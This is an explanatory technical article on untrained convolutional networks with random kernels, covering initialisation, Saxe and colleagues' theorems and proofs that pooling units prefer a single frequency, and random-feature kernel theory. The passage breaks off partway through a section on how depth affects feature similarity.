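# Convolutional networks with random, untrained kernels: why they work, what their units respond to, and how far they serve as baselines

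## What an untrained convolutional network is, and what "performs well" means

A convolutional neural network is a layered program for recognising patterns in images and other data arranged on a grid. Each layer slides small grids of weights (kernels, or filters) across its input and computes one number at every position. Normally, a training algorithm compares the network's answers with the correct ones for many labelled images and adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. In an untrained network, the weights keep their initial random values.

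In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues found that a simple classifier recognised objects almost as well from one layer of random kernels as from learned ones. Saxe, Koh and colleagues set out to explain this result in *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (2011). About a decade later, neuroscientists began to report single units in untrained networks that respond more to faces than to other objects. One would expect an untrained network to be useless, but how surprising these results are depends a good deal on what "untrained" covers and how performance is measured.

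### Kernels, units and pooling

*Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives a small example. The picture is six pixels high and eight wide, white (1) at both sides with a black band (0) down the middle four columns, so every row reads 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1. The kernel is one pixel high and two wide, with values 1 and −1. At each position, the layer multiplies each kernel value by the pixel under it and adds the products. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 over two white pixels, 1 over the step from white to black, and −1 over the step from black to white. Each row therefore yields 0 1 0 0 0 −1 0, which has seven outputs because a kernel two pixels wide fits into eight columns at seven positions. The kernel responds only to vertical edges, so every output is zero if the picture is turned so that the band lies flat.

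Strictly speaking, this operation is cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the kernel first. The difference does not matter for random kernels, because a flipped random kernel is another random kernel.

In practice, a layer applies many kernels. Each kernel's outputs form a channel, and its output at a single position is a unit. Units in the same channel share their weights and differ only in the patch of input they cover. A kernel extends through all the input's channels, so a k × k kernel over c channels has k²c weights. Most layers also add a constant, the bias, to each sum.

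Two more operations usually follow. Rectification, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), replaces every negative number with zero, which turns the example row into 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 and leaves only the white-to-black edge. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single linear operation. Pooling then combines neighbouring responses of the same kernel into one number. Max-pooling keeps the largest. Square pooling, the version that Saxe and colleagues analysed, adds up the squares of the responses, which gives 1 + 1 = 2 for the unrectified row. Shifting the black band one pixel to the right changes the outputs to 0 0 1 0 0 0 −1, but the sum of squares is still 2. The pooled response is therefore translation invariant for this shift, and the same holds for any two values in the kernel.

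That last point hints at why random kernels might be useful. Suppose a random draw gives 0.4 and −1.3 in place of 1 and −1. Each row now yields −0.9, 0.4, 0, 0, 0, −1.3, −0.9, and rectification leaves a single response of 0.4 at the white-to-black edge, so this kernel is a crude edge detector. Another draw, say 0.7 and 0.5, gives 1.2, 0.7, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1.2, which mostly tracks brightness. A layer with many random kernels will contain some of both kinds.

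A deep network stacks layers. A 2×2 kernel passed over a 3×3 picture produces a 2×2 grid of outputs, and a second 2×2 kernel applied to that grid produces one number that depends on all nine pixels. The part of the input that can affect a unit is called its receptive field, and it grows with each layer.

Most studies of single units use AlexNet, a deep network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 60 million parameters and five convolutional layers, some of them with max-pooling, followed by fully connected layers that turn the last convolutional outputs into class scores. Neuroscientists like it as a rough model of the ventral visual pathway, the brain's route for object recognition. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural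 networks*, gave AlexNet's kernels random weights, removed the fully connected layers and measured the fifth convolutional layer, Conv5, which has 43,264 units (256 channels of 13 by 13 positions). They counted the same kernel at two positions as two units because they found that selectivity differed between positions in a channel. Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022), in *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, used the same setup.

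### How the weights get their starting values

Random weights are usually drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and a spread that depends on the size of the layer. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) derives the spread for networks with ReLU.

Their argument follows the variance of the responses upwards through the network. A unit in layer l adds up n = k²c products of a weight w and an input x. If the weights are independent with mean zero, and the biases are zero, then

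Var[y_l] = n · Var[w] · E[x²],

where y_l is the unit's response before rectification. The inputs x are the rectified responses of the layer below. Those responses are symmetric around zero, and ReLU wipes out the negative half, so E[x²] is half of Var[y_(l−1)]. Each layer thus multiplies the variance by ½ · n · Var[w]. To keep the signal from growing or shrinking, one sets this factor to 1, which gives a standard deviation of √(2/n). For 3×3 kernels over 64 channels n is 576 and the standard deviation comes to about 0.059.

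The scaling matters for training because errors in it compound. If every layer rescales the signal by β, then L layers rescale it by β to the power L. AlexNet used a fixed standard deviation of 0.01 for its initial weights. He and colleagues calculated that, in a network with ten convolutional layers, this choice would make the gradient (the correction signal that training sends backwards) about 17,000 times weaker than under their own rule by the time it passed from the tenth layer to the second.

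The scale of the weights matters less in a network that won't be trained. As long as the biases are zero, multiplying all the weights of a ReLU layer by a positive constant multiplies the responses above it by the same constant, so the images a unit responds to most strongly stay the same. Baek and colleagues used a narrower spread, √(1/n). The shape of the distribution also seems to matter little. Saxe and colleagues tried uniform, Laplacian and Gaussian weights in their shallow networks and found no effect on classification, provided the distribution was centred on zero. The particular draw can matter, however, and they saw large enough differences between draws to recommend averaging over several.

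### Three things called a random network

The phrase covers at least three different objects, and confusing them leads to contradictory statements about the same images.

In a fully random network every weight is random, including those of the output layer, which produces one score per class. Leutenegger (2026), in *Untrained CNNs Match Backpropagation at V1*, tested such a network, with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally frequent classes. With weights drawn by He and colleagues' rule, it classified 10.0% of the images correctly, which is chance. The same architecture reached 82.4% after training with backpropagation, the standard algorithm. In *Slot Machines* (2021), networks with one fixed random weight per connection also performed at chance.

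The ten sets of output weights come from the same distribution, so by symmetry each of the ten scores is equally likely to be the largest for any given picture. Averaged over random draws of the weights, the network therefore picks the right class 10% of the time. This would be true even if the layers below computed perfect features, so the 10% accuracy can't be used to judge the kernels.

This makes one comparison in Leutenegger's accuracy table easy to misread. A network with spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a biologically inspired rule that changes a connection according to the timing of the activity on either side of it, scored 63.2%. As Leutenegger points out, that rule set only the convolutional weights, and backpropagation trained the fully connected layers. The gap between 10.0% and 63.2% therefore combines the benefits of learned kernels and a trained output stage. Separating them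 would require a result for random kernels with a trained output stage, which the table doesn't include.

That missing case is the usual meaning of "random network" in machine learning. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023), a review, defines it as a network in which part of the weights are random and fixed, and only the connections to the output are optimised. The fixed part supplies random features. The trained part, called the readout, is usually linear: it assigns each feature a weight for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Saxe and colleagues used a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of this type, and their best network with random kernels reached 53.2% accuracy on a greyscale version of CIFAR-10. Networks with random kernels can therefore score 10% or 53% on much the same pictures, depending on whether the output layer is trained. The two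 architectures also differ, but by the symmetry argument this does not affect the 10%.

Even within this meaning, comparing results requires checking exactly what the experimenters trained. *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018) tested random versions of two much deeper networks, ResNet18 and DenseNet40, with only the final layer trained. On CIFAR-10, both scored below Saxe and colleagues' 53.2% and another group's 74.8%. The paper suggests this is because the earlier groups trained more than the final layer. That seems doubtful for Saxe and colleagues, who describe training only the support vector machine. For their result, the difference in depth may be the better explanation.

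A shuffled network is a trained network whose weights have been randomly reordered within each layer. Shuffling destroys the learned patterns in the kernels, but each layer keeps exactly the same set of values, which training produced. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) called an AlexNet with permuted weights "untrained" in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*. A second abstract at that meeting, on units selective for number, used the word the same way. A year later, the same laboratory's paper on face-selective units used fresh Gaussian draws instead.

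Shuffling can also be more or less thorough. *Hierarchical Sparse Coding of Objects in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* uses three versions: one mixes weights across all channels and kernels, another moves whole kernels between channels, and the third mixes weights across kernels but keeps the order of the channels. A network whose kernels have been moved whole still contains every learned filter, though in the wrong place, so it would be odd to call it untrained.

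*Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* compares networks with recordings from the second visual area of the cortex. Weights shuffled within each filter, which keep their trained values, fit the recordings slightly better than fresh random weights, though both fit poorly. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* uses the two as separate controls, which seems the right practice. Fresh weights remove the effect of training, and shuffled weights test whether the result depends on the size of the weights.

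In related work, the weights stay random but something else is trained. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) gives each random weight a score, leaves its value fixed, and uses the scores to choose which weights to keep. On CIFAR-10, in wide and deep networks, the resulting subnetworks did as well as networks with learned weights. *Slot Machines* similarly picks one of several random values for each connection. Both methods use labelled images to make these choices, so they are a form of training.

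### The yardsticks and the image sets

A claim that random kernels perform well is thus a claim about features plus a trained readout. Judging it requires knowing chance accuracy, the accuracy of the same readout on raw pixels, and the accuracy of a trained network of the same design. Raw pixels can be a strong baseline. A support vector machine trained on them scored 28.2% on Saxe and colleagues' greyscale CIFAR-10 but 72.6% on their version of NORB, an easier set, so a score of 75% would be far above the pixel baseline on CIFAR-10 but only slightly above it on NORB.

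Four image sets recur in the literature:

- Caltech-101 has 101 categories of objects gathered from the web, and chance is about 1%. The usual test allows only 30 training images per category, which is hard on networks that must learn everything: LeCun (2009) gave a recognition rate of 29.0% for a fully supervised convolutional network.
- NORB consists of stereo photographs of toys in five categories under changing viewpoints and lighting, so chance is 20%. It belongs to the problem that LeCun (2006), in *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, described as recognising categories regardless of pose, illumination and clutter.
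- CIFAR-10, as Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes it, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and exactly 1,000 test images per class.
- ImageNet, in the version that Krizhevsky and colleagues used for AlexNet, has 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Chance is 0.1%.

### Useful features and selective units

Two findings about untrained networks need explaining. First, their features are useful, meaning that a readout trained on them does much better than chance and often better than one trained on pixels. Second, they contain selective units, which are single units that respond more to one category of images than to others according to a statistical test. For example, Baek and colleagues required a face-selective unit to have a significantly higher mean response to faces than to every other category in their set.

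Whether a network has selective units and whether its features are useful for classification are independent questions. A readout combines thousands of units and can tell two classes apart when no single unit does. A network might also have a few hundred reliably face-selective units and still be poor at distinguishing the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Finding selective units takes labelled images but no training of weights, whereas testing features with a readout requires training the readout. Baek and colleagues draw this distinction when they contrast the tuning of single units with work in which only a readout learns. Their face-detection test, however, trains a support vector machine on the responses, so it is evidence of useful features.

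Saxe and colleagues proved that a single pooling unit above a random kernel responds most strongly to a wave pattern of one particular spacing and orientation, wherever the wave's crests fall. They offered this property of single units as a reason why whole layers of them are useful to a classifier.

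## Proof: one random convolution-and-pooling layer prefers a single frequency

In 2009, Jarrett and colleagues took pooling units above random kernels and searched for the input that drove each one hardest, adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the response. The computer vision lecture slides *Neural networks* reproduce their findings. The random kernels looked like static, but the best inputs were faint, noisy stripes that resembled the best inputs for trained kernels. Shifted copies of a pattern gave similar responses. Saxe and colleagues explained these results with a theorem about a simplified layer, for which they could calculate the best input exactly.

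### The model

A pooling unit sees a patch x of n × n pixels. A kernel f of k × k weights visits every position in the patch where it fits entirely, which makes (n − k + 1)² positions, and the unit adds up the squares of the responses:

p_v(x) = Σ (response of f at position (a, b))², summed over all positions (a, b).

The subscript v stands for "valid" convolution, the ordinary kind in which the kernel never hangs over the edge. (Here n is the width of the patch. In the formula for starting weights it was the number of weights in a kernel.)

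Doubling every pixel value quadruples the response p_v, so asking which patch gives the largest response makes sense only for inputs of equal magnitude. Saxe and colleagues require unit length, ‖x‖ = 1, which means that the squared pixel values add up to 1. Pixel values may be negative, for example when brightness is measured relative to a mid-grey.

Without pooling, the unit-length input that produces the strongest response from a single unit has the same shape as the kernel, f/‖f‖. For a random kernel, that input is a patch of static. Saxe and colleagues proved that with pooling, the best input for a random kernel instead has a single frequency.

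To get an exact answer, they replaced ordinary convolution with circular convolution, in which the kernel visits all n² positions and, where it runs off one side of the patch, wraps around to the opposite side. The resulting response is p_c. The two kinds of convolution agree in the interior and differ only near the edges. Real layers do not wrap around, but Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, note that the approximation has become standard in theoretical work on convolutions.

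### Theorem 2.1 and its proof

Pad the kernel with zeros until it has the size of the patch, and decompose the padded kernel into waves with the discrete Fourier transform. Each wave has a frequency (v, h), meaning v cycles down the patch and h cycles across it, and an amplitude. Theorem 2.1 concerns the frequency with the largest amplitude. Provided that this is not the zero frequency, an input of unit length that maximises p_c is

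x[m, s] = (√2/n) · cos(2πmv/n + 2πsh/n + φ),

where m and s number the rows and columns and the phase φ, which fixes where the crests fall, can take any value. This is a pattern of parallel stripes. The ratio of v to h sets their orientation.

The proof is easiest to follow for a single row of n pixels.

We first write the convolution as a matrix. Each response is the dot product of the input x with a row that holds the kernel's weights and zeros elsewhere. The next response uses the same row shifted one place to the right, with wrap-around. Stacking these rows gives a square matrix C, known as a circulant matrix. The responses are the entries of Cx, so p_c(x) = ‖Cx‖².

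Now feed this matrix a wave. Let w_j[m] = exp(2πi·jm/n), the complex form of a wave with j cycles across the row. Moving such a wave by q pixels only multiplies it by a constant, exp(2πi·jq/n). The kernel's response to it at position m is therefore

Σ_q f[q] · w_j[m + q] = w_j[m] · Σ_q f[q] · exp(2πi·jq/n) = λ_j · w_j[m].

C multiplies the wave by a number λ_j, so the wave is an eigenvector of C with eigenvalue λ_j. The magnitude |λ_j| is the amplitude of frequency j in the padded kernel. This holds for any values of f. Nick Higham's explainer *What Is a Circulant Matrix?* (2022) gives the general result that the Fourier transform diagonalises every circulant matrix, and the eigenvalues are the transform of its first column.

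Next, write the input itself as a sum of waves with coefficients z_j, scaled so that Σ|z_j|² = ‖x‖² = 1. Because the convolution only rescales each wave,

p_c(x) = Σ_j |λ_j|² · |z_j|².

The response is a weighted average of the kernel's squared amplitudes, with weights set by the input. This average is largest when all the weight is on the largest squared amplitude. The best input therefore uses only the kernel's strongest frequency, even when many others are nearly as strong, as they are in random kernels.

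The pixels must also be real numbers, so the coefficients at frequencies j and −j must be complex conjugates, and the weight must split equally between them. This split does not reduce the response, because a kernel with real weights has the same amplitude at j and −j. Setting the two coefficients to exp(iφ)/√2 and exp(−iφ)/√2 and adding up the waves gives √(2/n) · cos(2πjm/n + φ). The phase φ can take any value because the response does not depend on it.

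The same steps work for a square patch, with an n² × n² matrix made of circulant blocks in a circulant arrangement. Sedghi and colleagues prove that the singular values of this matrix (the factors by which it stretches its inputs) are the magnitudes of the kernel's two-dimensional Fourier transform. The appendix of Saxe and colleagues' paper lists the eigenvalues with an extra factor of n², which doesn't affect the result because it multiplies all of them equally.

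The proviso about zero frequency excludes kernels that respond most to uniform brightness, such as the two-weight kernel (0.7, 0.5) from the previous section. A kernel with weights a and b has squared amplitude a² + b² + 2ab·cos θ for a wave that advances by the angle θ per pixel. This is largest at θ = 0 when a and b have the same sign and at θ = 180° when their signs differ. The best input is therefore a uniform patch for (0.7, 0.5) and a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel for the edge detector (1, −1). The phase of the alternating pattern is not entirely free, because the pattern can only flip its sign, but the flip does not change the squared responses. A kernel needs at least three weights to prefer a frequency between these two extremes.

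The other complication is that several frequencies could tie for strongest, and the best input could then mix several waves. In an earlier version of the paper, Saxe and colleagues point out that if the weights are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, there is a single strongest frequency with probability one. The proof uses randomness only to rule out ties.

### An example with three weights

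Take the kernel (1.0, 0.2, −0.9) on a row of eight pixels. At frequency 2 a wave completes a cycle every four pixels, so each pixel is a quarter-turn, and multiplying by i once per pixel gives λ = 1.0 + 0.2i − 0.9i² = 1.9 + 0.2i. Its squared magnitude is 3.61 + 0.04 = 3.65. At frequency 0 the weights simply add up to 0.3, which gives 0.09. The full list is:

| Cycles across the row | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
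|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared amplitude | 0.09 | 1.88 | 3.65 | 1.82 | 0.01 |

According to the theorem, the best input is a wave at frequency 2 with height √(2/8) = 0.5. With the phase at zero this is

0.5, 0, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.

The first response is 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.95. The eight responses are 0.95, −0.1, −0.95, 0.1 and the same four again. Their squares add up to 4 × 0.9025 + 4 × 0.01 = 3.65, which matches the prediction in the table. Moving the wave by half a pixel gives the input 0.354 × (1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1). The responses are now ±0.74 and ±0.60, but their squares still add up to 3.65.

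Other inputs of the same length produce weaker responses. The pooling unit's response is 0.09 to a uniform row, 1.85 to a single bright pixel, and 1.87 to a row that is light on one half and dark on the other. A copy of the kernel, scaled to unit length, is the best possible input for a single unit, but the pooling unit's response to it is only 2.73. The copy produces one very strong response and several weak ones, whereas the wave produces fairly strong responses at half of the positions.

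The average over random inputs is also 1.85. A random input direction puts the same expected weight on each of the eight Fourier coefficients, so the average response is the mean of the squared amplitudes, (0.09 + 2 × 1.88 + 2 × 3.65 + 2 × 1.82 + 0.01)/8. The values at frequencies 1 to 3 count twice, once for j and once for −j. This mean always equals ‖f‖², the sum of the kernel's squared weights, which here is 1 + 0.04 + 0.81.

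The wave thus gets about twice the average response. The preference of a larger random kernel can be estimated with a rough calculation that is not in the paper. A 6 × 6 kernel with Gaussian weights has 16 independent pairs of frequencies whose squared amplitudes follow an exponential distribution, each with a mean equal to the average response. The expected maximum of 16 such draws is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16, or about 3.4, times the mean. The expected peak is somewhat higher because the spectrum can also peak between these frequencies. The largest possible peak is 36 times the average, but only kernels whose weights all have the same size and a uniform or regularly alternating sign can reach it. A random kernel therefore clearly prefers one frequency, but its tuning is broad.

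### Why free phase means shift tolerance

Sliding a wave sideways changes only its phase, so if every phase gives the maximal response, the wave can lie anywhere in the patch without reducing the response. Saxe and colleagues conclude from this property of the best input that the architecture is translation invariant.

With circular convolution, p_c is unchanged when any input shifts, not just the best one. A shift multiplies each coefficient z_j by a number of magnitude 1, and the formula in the proof depends on the input only through |z_j|².

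Individual units lack this tolerance. In the example, the first unit's response falls from 0.95 to 0.1 when the wave moves right by one pixel. The neighbouring units make up for the loss because one unit is at a crest when another is at a zero crossing, and the squares of a sine and a cosine add up to a constant.

The unit has to square the responses before adding them. Without squaring, the sum would equal the total of the kernel's weights times the total of the pixels, so for a given kernel it would depend only on the image's overall brightness. For the best wave, the plain responses 0.95, −0.1, −0.95 and 0.1 add up to zero. Jarrett and colleagues gave this cancellation as the reason average pooling works badly unless a step such as taking absolute values comes first.

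The drawback of this tolerance is that the response contains no information about phase at any frequency, so the unit responds identically to any two patches with the same energy at each frequency. A single bright dot has equal energy at all frequencies, and some patches of static with the same property draw exactly the same response. Objects differ largely in how their edges are arranged, and a classifier can recover these arrangements only by comparing pooling units that cover different parts of the image.

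### Ordinary convolution

Object recognition networks normally use valid convolution, so Saxe and colleagues needed a second result. Theorem 2.2 states that there is a wave x_sin for which, whatever other input x of unit length one tries,

p_v(x_sin) ≥ p_v(x) − 4k³‖f‖²/n.

A wave falls short of the best possible input by at most 4k³‖f‖²/n, and for a given kernel this bound shrinks as the patch grows.

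The proof compares the two kinds of convolution position by position. Circular convolution computes everything that valid convolution computes, plus the responses at the positions where the kernel wraps around. Since these extra responses enter as squares, p_c is never smaller than p_v. Let x* be the best input for valid convolution. Then

p_v(x*) ≤ p_c(x*) ≤ p_c(x_sin) = p_v(x_sin) + E,

where the second inequality is Theorem 2.1 and E is the sum of the squared responses of the wave at the wrapped positions. It remains to show that E is small. A wave of unit length spreads over the whole patch, so none of its pixels exceeds √2/n. The kernel touches k² pixels at a time, which limits each squared response to ‖f‖² · 2k²/n². There are 2(k − 1)n − (k − 1)² wrapped positions, fewer than 2kn. Multiplying the two limits gives 4k³‖f‖²/n.

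In the earlier version of the paper, Saxe and colleagues showed only that the gap vanishes as n goes to infinity, and plotted one case converging. The published theorem adds an explicit rate, so we can ask how large a patch has to be.

### How much the second theorem guarantees

The following check is not in the paper. A pooling unit's response can never exceed k²‖f‖², because any squared amplitude of the kernel is at most (Σ|f|)², which is at most k²‖f‖². The theorem guarantees that the wave comes within 4k³‖f‖²/n of the best input. This guarantee is informative only if the allowance is smaller than the upper bound on the response, which requires n > 4k, a patch more than four times as wide as the kernel.

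The paper's illustration, which shows six random 6 × 6 kernels with their best 20 × 20 inputs, does not meet this condition, because the allowance of 43.2‖f‖² exceeds the ceiling of 36‖f‖². The networks that Saxe and colleagues used for classification do not meet it either. Their kernels were 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels wide, and they pooled over 3 × 3, 5 × 5 or 9 × 9 responses. When the kernel moves one pixel at a time (a stride of 1), a unit that pools over P × P responses sees a patch of width n = k + P − 1. The most favourable case, k = 4 with P = 9, gives a patch 12 pixels wide, but the theorem requires more than 16.

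The illustration is still good evidence that the conclusion holds at these sizes. Saxe and colleagues numerically computed the best inputs for valid convolution and found recognisably the same stripes as in the circular case, with noticeable differences only near the border.

A small change to the argument also gives a lower bound that is always positive. A wave at the best frequency produces responses that also form a wave across the n² positions. Averaged over phases, every position contributes equally to the sum of squares, and valid convolution keeps (n − k + 1)² of the n² positions. So for at least one phase, p_v(x_sin) is at least ((n − k + 1)/n)² times the largest value of p_c, which is at least as large as any value of p_v. For the sizes in the paper's illustration, this factor is (15/20)², so the wave achieves at least 56% of the maximum. The figure is the same for 4 × 4 kernels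 with 9 × 9 pooling.

In the three-weight example, valid convolution keeps six of the eight positions, and the wave's response drops from 3.65 to 2.74. The best possible input for those six positions reaches 3.13, so the wave achieves 87% of the optimum, while the guaranteed minimum is 75%.

For some of the tested networks, even the improved guarantee is weak. With 16 × 16 kernels and 3 × 3 pooling, it falls to (3/18)², less than 3%. This partly reflects how the units themselves behave. As the pooling region shrinks to a single position, the pooling unit becomes an ordinary unit, whose best input is a copy of its kernel. Frequency preference comes from pooling and requires a pooling region that is not tiny compared with the kernel. Shift tolerance also requires a wide enough region, because squared responses to a wave repeat every half wavelength, and a region much narrower than that covers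 a crest for some phases and a zero crossing for others.

Half of the settings in the paper's grid used a stride of 2, where the kernel skips every other position, and the theorem does not cover these. In the example, a stride of 2 leaves the first, third, fifth and seventh responses. The wave with phase zero then scores 4 × 0.95² = 3.61, but after a shift of one pixel it scores 4 × 0.1² = 0.04. The unit is no longer shift tolerant for the pattern it responds to most. In a full two-dimensional layer the loss is usually less extreme, because it depends on how the wavelength fits the stride, but free phase is no longer guaranteed.

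### Rectification, max-pooling and depth

The proof depends on squaring the responses, which few later networks do. For the absolute values that Jarrett and colleagues used, a similar calculation shows that a single-frequency input is still close to optimal. The sum of N absolute responses is at most √N times the square root of the sum of their squares. With circular convolution, a wave at the strongest frequency and a suitable phase reaches at least 2√2/π, or about 90%, of the largest value this bound allows. This agrees with the gratings that Jarrett and colleagues found, although the estimate leaves out their layer's squashing nonlinearity and contrast normalisation.

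ReLU behaves differently because it removes half of a wave's total response but none of a uniform patch's if the kernel's weights have a positive sum. The difference appears when the last weight of the example changes from −0.9 to −0.3. The strongest frequency is still 2, and with square pooling the layer responds more to the wave (1.73) than to the uniform row (0.81). When the layer instead rectifies the eight responses and adds them up, it responds more to the uniform row (2.55) than to the wave (1.86).

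The frequency result does not hold with max-pooling. For an input of unit length, the largest single response is at most ‖f‖, and a copy of the kernel scaled to that length reaches this bound. The best input is again a patch of static, which can lie anywhere in the pooling region, so the unit still tolerates shifts. This matters for the evidence on face-selective units because AlexNet combines ReLU with max-pooling.

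Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*, extend the result about shifts to networks of any depth. Their analysis allows very general kernels, including random ones, and several nonlinearities, including ReLU, but not max-pooling. They prove that the features of a network with pooling become progressively more translation invariant with depth. Without pooling, the features shift with the input at any depth. They attribute the invariance to the network's structure rather than its particular kernels, as Saxe and colleagues did for one layer. Their theorem does not identify a preferred input.

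The frequency preference also holds for inputs with several channels, such as colour images. Sedghi and colleagues show that a convolution with many channels still treats each frequency separately. The best input for one kernel with square pooling and wrap-around is therefore a wave of the same frequency in every channel. The kernel determines the wave's strength in each channel and the offsets between channels, so only the common phase is free.

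The theorem also does not identify the images that most strongly activate a unit in a deeper layer, such as the fifth layer of an untrained network. Applied to a second layer, it would describe the best pattern of first-layer outputs, which is a wave with as many negative values as positive ones. No image can produce that pattern, because outputs that have passed through squaring or ReLU are never negative.

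### From a preferred wave to a useful layer

Theorem 2.1 holds for every kernel, trained or random, so it can't explain an advantage of random kernels. But it removes one reason for expecting them to be useless. Engineers often build recognition systems on Gabor filters, hand-designed patches of stripes that respond to one orientation and spacing. A pooling unit above a random kernel is sensitive to similar patterns, even though nobody designed the kernel. To test whether this helps a classifier, Saxe and colleagues gave each position its own random kernel, which lowered average accuracy by a few points.

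A pooling unit also responds to frequencies other than its preferred one, according to the formula p_c(x) = Σ|λ_j|²|z_j|². In the example, it responds about half as strongly to frequencies 1 and 3 as to its preferred frequency. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the real image that excites a unit most may have strong contrast at a frequency the kernel passes only moderately well, and it need not look like the preferred stripes.

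A classifier uses many kernels at once, so the differences between their preferred frequencies matter. Cazenavette, Julin and Lucey (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing*, credit Saxe and colleagues with the argument about single kernels and add a hypothesis about banks of kernels. They padded random kernels with zeros, computed each one's Fourier transform, and took the largest magnitude at every frequency. The region of the frequency domain covered by the kernels grew rapidly as they added more. They propose that random kernels supply features from all frequencies and that the trained weights combining channels select the useful mixtures. In an experiment that supports this, a network that applied the same nine random kernels to every input channel was much less accurate than one with different kernels for each channel. They trained all the channel-mixing weights in every layer,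 so their networks had much more freedom than a linear readout on fixed features.

The theorems and the coverage hypothesis don't predict classification accuracy, and the proof doesn't involve labels, training examples or test error. Misiakiewicz and Mei (2021), in *Learning with convolution and pooling operations in kernel methods*, calculate the test error for a single layer of convolution and pooling, but they replace photographs with random strings of +1 and −1 and the finite network with an idealised kernel method.

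## Kernel theory: what many random features preserve, and what depth does to them

Saxe and colleagues' theorem describes a single pooling unit, but a classifier uses thousands of units at once. A separate theory, from kernel methods, covers large numbers of random units. In kernel methods, a "kernel" is a function that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar they are, not a small grid of weights. From here on, "kernel function" refers to the similarity function and "filter" to the grid of weights.

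A kernel method compares a new input x with every training example x_i and takes a weighted sum of the similarities, f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x), where the weights α_i are trained. It can learn curved class boundaries, but it becomes slow with many examples because training needs the similarity of every pair of them.

### Random features approximate a kernel function

Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, sped this up by replacing the kernel function with an average over random features. Draw m random weight vectors w_1, …, w_m, choose a nonlinear function s, and describe each input by the list

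z(x) = (1/√m) · (s(w_1·x), …, s(w_m·x)).

The inner product z(x)·z(y) is then the average of m independent products s(w_i·x)·s(w_i·y). As m grows, this average approaches the expected value of one such product, which is a kernel function, k(x, y) = E[s(w·x)·s(w·y)].

A linear readout on these features approximates the kernel method that uses k. If ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) trains the readout, the best weight vector is a linear combination of the training examples' features, Σ α_i z(x_i), so the output for a new input x is Σ α_i z(x_i)·z(x). The kernel method's output has the same form, with the exact similarity k(x_i, x) in place of the approximation z(x_i)·z(x).

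The error of an average of m independent draws falls like 1/√m. Rahimi and Recht used random waves as features to estimate the similarity between two inputs, and showed that for a given pair the probability of an error larger than ε is at most 2·exp(−mε²/2). With 1,000 waves, the probability of an error larger than 0.1 is at most 1.3%. Getting the same bound for an error of 0.05 takes 4,000 waves.

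In their experiments, ridge regression on 500 random waves had an error rate of 14.9% on Adult, a data set with 32,000 examples, after nine seconds of training. An exact support vector machine had an error rate of 15.1% after seven minutes. The type of feature mattered more on Forest Cover, which has 522,000 examples. There, 5,000 random waves gave an error rate of 11.6%, while the exact method and a second type of random feature, based on randomly shifted grids, both gave 2.2%.

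### The kernel function of a random ReLU layer

For a layer of ReLU units with standard Gaussian weights, the kernel function has a simple formula. If θ is the angle between the inputs x and y, then

k(x, y) = (‖x‖‖y‖/2π) · (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

The derivation takes place in the plane that contains x and y, because no other part of w affects w·x or w·y. Within this plane, w has a uniformly random direction φ and a squared length that averages 2. Measure φ from x. Both units of the pair, w·x and w·y, are positive only when w points to within 90° of both inputs, which leaves directions from θ − π/2 to π/2. The expected product is therefore

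2‖x‖‖y‖ · (1/2π) ∫ cos φ · cos(φ − θ) dφ

over that range, and the integral equals ½(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ).

Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derived this formula as one of a family of arc-cosine kernels. Their version has 1/π in front because their definition includes a factor of 2. *Sparsity-depth Tradeoff in Infinitely Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2023) gives the version with 2π as the special case where half the units in a layer are active.

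When the two inputs are identical, θ is zero and the formula gives ‖x‖²/2. This is the same halving by ReLU that the rule for starting weights corrects. Dividing by this factor yields the cosine of the angle between the two inputs' features:

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

*Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) plots this curve next to samples from a random layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units.

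### What depth does

Cho and Saul apply the formula once per layer, which gives the similarity of two inputs after any number of wide random layers. For two inputs at right angles, with cosine 0, the first layer gives 1/π, or 0.32. That is an angle of 71°, and putting it into the formula gives 0.49 after the second layer. The sequence continues:

| Random ReLU layers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
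| Cosine of the two inputs' features | 0 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.87 |

Unrelated inputs thus become more similar with depth. When x and y are at right angles, w·x and w·y are independent, so the expected product of the rectified responses is the product of their averages. These averages are positive because ReLU never outputs a negative number, and they account for the whole cosine of 0.32 after the first layer. Subtracting each unit's average response over many inputs would return the cosine to 0.

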